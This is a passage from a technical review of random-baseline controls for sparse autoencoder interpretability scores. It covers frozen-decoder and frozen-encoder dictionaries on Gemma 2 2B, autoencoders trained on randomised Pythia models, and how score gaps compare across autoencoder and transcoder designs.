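The random encoder scored 0.694, which was 0.096 lower. With three runs per version and a standard deviation of about 0.011, a difference of 0.025 would be enough to rule out noise from reseeding, so the interpretability score clearly passes this control. But 0.694 is high for a dictionary that has learned nothing, partly because of SAEBench's mix of passages. A scorer that always answered no would get about 0.71 on them, so the descriptions of the random latents may have been almost useless.

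### Autoencoders trained with random parts

In the abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reported interpretability scores of 0.87 for a random baseline and 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. For the baseline, unlike Chanin, they froze part of each dictionary at random values and trained the rest on 500 million tokens.

Their main dictionaries had 73,728 latents, also at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For the interpretability scores they used dictionaries with an L0 of 160 and sampled 200 live latents from each. GPT-4o mini described each latent from up to 15 of its most strongly activating passages, then judged 50 activating passages of varying strength and 50 random ones. These are the results for BatchTopK:

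| Version | Encoder directions | Decoder directions | Variance explained | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Learned | Learned | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Learned | Kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Frozen decoder | Learned | Random | 0.57 | Probably 0.87 |
| Frozen encoder | Random | Learned | 0.48 | At most about 0.79 |

The last two scores are inferences from other figures in the paper. Korznikov and colleagues write that roughly 30 percent of the frozen-encoder latents scored above 0.7. The mean would be highest if those latents scored 1 and the rest scored 0.7, which gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79. The abstract's 0.87 therefore can't be the frozen encoder's score. It is probably the fully frozen decoder's, since the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88, but it could come from a different autoencoder design.

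The near match thus applies to dictionaries whose encoders were free to learn. The soft-frozen decoder's deficit of 0.02 could also be noise, because each score comes from one run on 200 latents. If single latents vary as much as in SAEBench, a difference must be at least 0.025 to be distinguishable from noise.

### What the frozen dictionaries could still learn

In both studies, controls with trained encoders scored the same as ordinary dictionaries or nearly so, while those with random encoders scored much lower. The controls with trained encoders were Chanin's shuffled decoder and the frozen decoders of Korznikov and colleagues. With a random encoder, the score fell by 0.096 in one study and by at least 0.11 in the other, though these gaps are on different scales because only one of the test sets was balanced.

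The frozen-decoder experiment adds to Chanin's result by suggesting that an encoder can learn describable patterns even when the decoder directions stay random throughout training. Chanin's encoder learned its firing patterns alongside a normal decoder, which Chanin shuffled only after training.

Those directions did carry some information, however. For the frozen decoder, Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so more of them pointed in directions where activations vary a lot. This raised the variance explained to 0.57, compared with 0.43 when directions were drawn evenly from the whole space.

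The soft-frozen decoder had much more freedom than its name suggests. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction r. A direction at that limit is

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where u can be any direction of length 1 at right angles to r. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random r is nearly at right angles to any particular feature, so training can point u almost straight at the feature. The latent then has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to it. By comparison, the closest of 73,728 purely random directions would typically reach only about 0.09.

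Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given feature lying within any latent's permitted range is at most about 10⁻³¹⁶, and conclude that the dictionary must work by combining nearly fixed random directions. The calculation rules out an exact match with an arbitrary feature, but a cosine similarity of 0.6 is a substantial partial match, and the soft-frozen decoder explained correspondingly much more variance than the fully frozen one (0.79 against 0.57). The soft-frozen decoder is therefore a weak control for what a dictionary has learned, even in tests that use the decoder.

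The frozen encoder is the relevant control for interpretability scores. Its latents could learn only their firing thresholds, yet 30 percent of them scored above 0.7 on a balanced test, which is perhaps surprising. One likely reason is that they fire rarely. With 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, the average latent fires on one token in 460. Similar text tends to produce similar activations, so the few tokens with the highest readouts along a random direction will often have something in common. The examples that Korznikov and colleagues print, such as words for kindness and positive traits, come from the best-scoring latents in each sample, so they are weak evidence about typical ones.

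### Autoencoders for untrained language models

Researchers can also randomise the language model and train the dictionary normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the models before any training, and also after replacing their trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one version they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.

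A harsher control replaced every token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise each time the token occurred, so the model received no consistent vector for a word such as "black".

They trained TopK autoencoders with k = 32 on all of these and scored 100 latents from each by fuzzing, using AUC. On the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near the chance level of 0.5. In smaller models, the randomised versions scored further below the trained ones. With only 100 latents per dictionary, gaps of up to about 0.04 could go unnoticed, so the overlapping scores weren't necessarily equal.

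A random network can produce describable latents because it preserves much of the structure of its input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

A random network preserves the sparse features of its input and changes only their directions, so an autoencoder can often recover them. For a language model, the simplest such features are the tokens. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks can make their outputs look sparser than their inputs, but they leave open which effect matters more.

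The latents from randomised models mostly fired on single tokens. In the untrained model, one fired on "papers" and another on "trainers". Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of a latent's activation across tokens, which is low when one or a few tokens account for nearly all the activation. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, and some latents had both high entropy and a high score. One at layer 20 fired on the first part of surnames such as Dunham, Jolie and Colman, and scored 0.90. In the randomised models, latents that fired on many different tokens tended to score badly.

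Heap and colleagues first released the paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They have since changed the title to focus on the metrics, and they state in the current version that autoencoders may capture much more from trained models than from random ones. They recommend adding random baselines and direct measures of how abstract latents are.

This control doesn't undermine comparisons between dictionaries for the same trained model, since they all use the same activations. But it shows that a high mean can come from latents for single tokens. A design with more of these latents could score higher than another while giving researchers less information about what the model has learned. Reporting the entropy along with the score would reveal this.

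Heap and colleagues also ran two controls on Pythia-1B that varied the autoencoder itself. The first used very small autoencoders, with k = 4 and twice as many latents as the activation has dimensions, instead of 64 times as many. These reconstructed activations clearly worse but had similar interpretability scores. The second compared autoencoders trained on 1 million and 1 billion tokens. The undertrained ones scored slightly lower in the earliest layers and much lower in later ones. Fuzzing scores can therefore be used to detect some bad dictionaries, but not others that are easy to identify from their reconstruction error.

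### The gap as a scale for architectures

Chanin's gap of 0.096 between a trained and a random encoder is a rough scale for judging other differences. The table lists published differences on Gemma 2 2B, measured with SAEBench's procedure or a closely related one.

| Comparison | Difference | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained encoder against random encoder | 0.096 | 100% |
| Transcoder latents against MLP neurons with all activations | 0.080 | 83% |
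| BatchTopK against TopK, GPT-5-mini as scorer | 0.045 | 47% |
| 65,000 latents against 16,000 | 0.019 | 20% |
| Smallest reliable difference between two single runs | 0.016 | 17% |
| Transcoder against MLP-output autoencoder | 0.008 | 8% |
| Four autoencoder designs, five training seeds each | 0.001 | 1% |

Most differences between trained dictionaries are small compared with the distance from a random encoder to a trained one. The difference between BatchTopK and TopK is an exception, but it comes from one dictionary of each kind and 128 latents per dictionary. The smallest difference that a single pair of runs can reliably detect is about a sixth of the distance from random to trained.

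The percentages are approximate because the gap comes from one autoencoder at one layer, scored with 200 latents per run. The same autoencoder scored 0.820 in Chanin's main experiment, which differs from 0.790 by almost a third of the gap. The random encoder might also have scored differently if each latent had its own threshold, as in the original.

Converting the gap to another test is even less certain. SAEBench uses about 4 activating passages and 10 random ones. If the trained encoder's advantage came entirely from the scorer recognising more activating passages, the hit rate would be 0.096 × 14/4 = 0.34 higher, and the gap on a balanced test would be 0.17. If it came entirely from fewer false alarms, the false alarm rate would be 0.096 × 14/10 = 0.13 lower, and the balanced gap would be 0.07. The transcoder leads of 0.041 to 0.151 on fuzzing could therefore be anywhere from a quarter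 of the balanced gap to more than twice it, before allowing for the differences between fuzzing and detection.

Each comparison needs its own random control, scored on the same passages by the same language models. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their frozen versions alongside any new design. They say the same method would work for transcoders and crosscoders, but they did not test it on either. Chanin's random encoder is a sufficient control for interpretability scores alone, and it requires tuning a threshold but no training.

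Such a control would be particularly useful for explaining the transcoders' lead over autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, because transcoders read the MLP's input and these autoencoders read its output. Researchers could score a random encoder on each vector, with the same width and L0. If random directions scored higher on the input, part of the lead would probably come from the choice of vector rather than the training objective.
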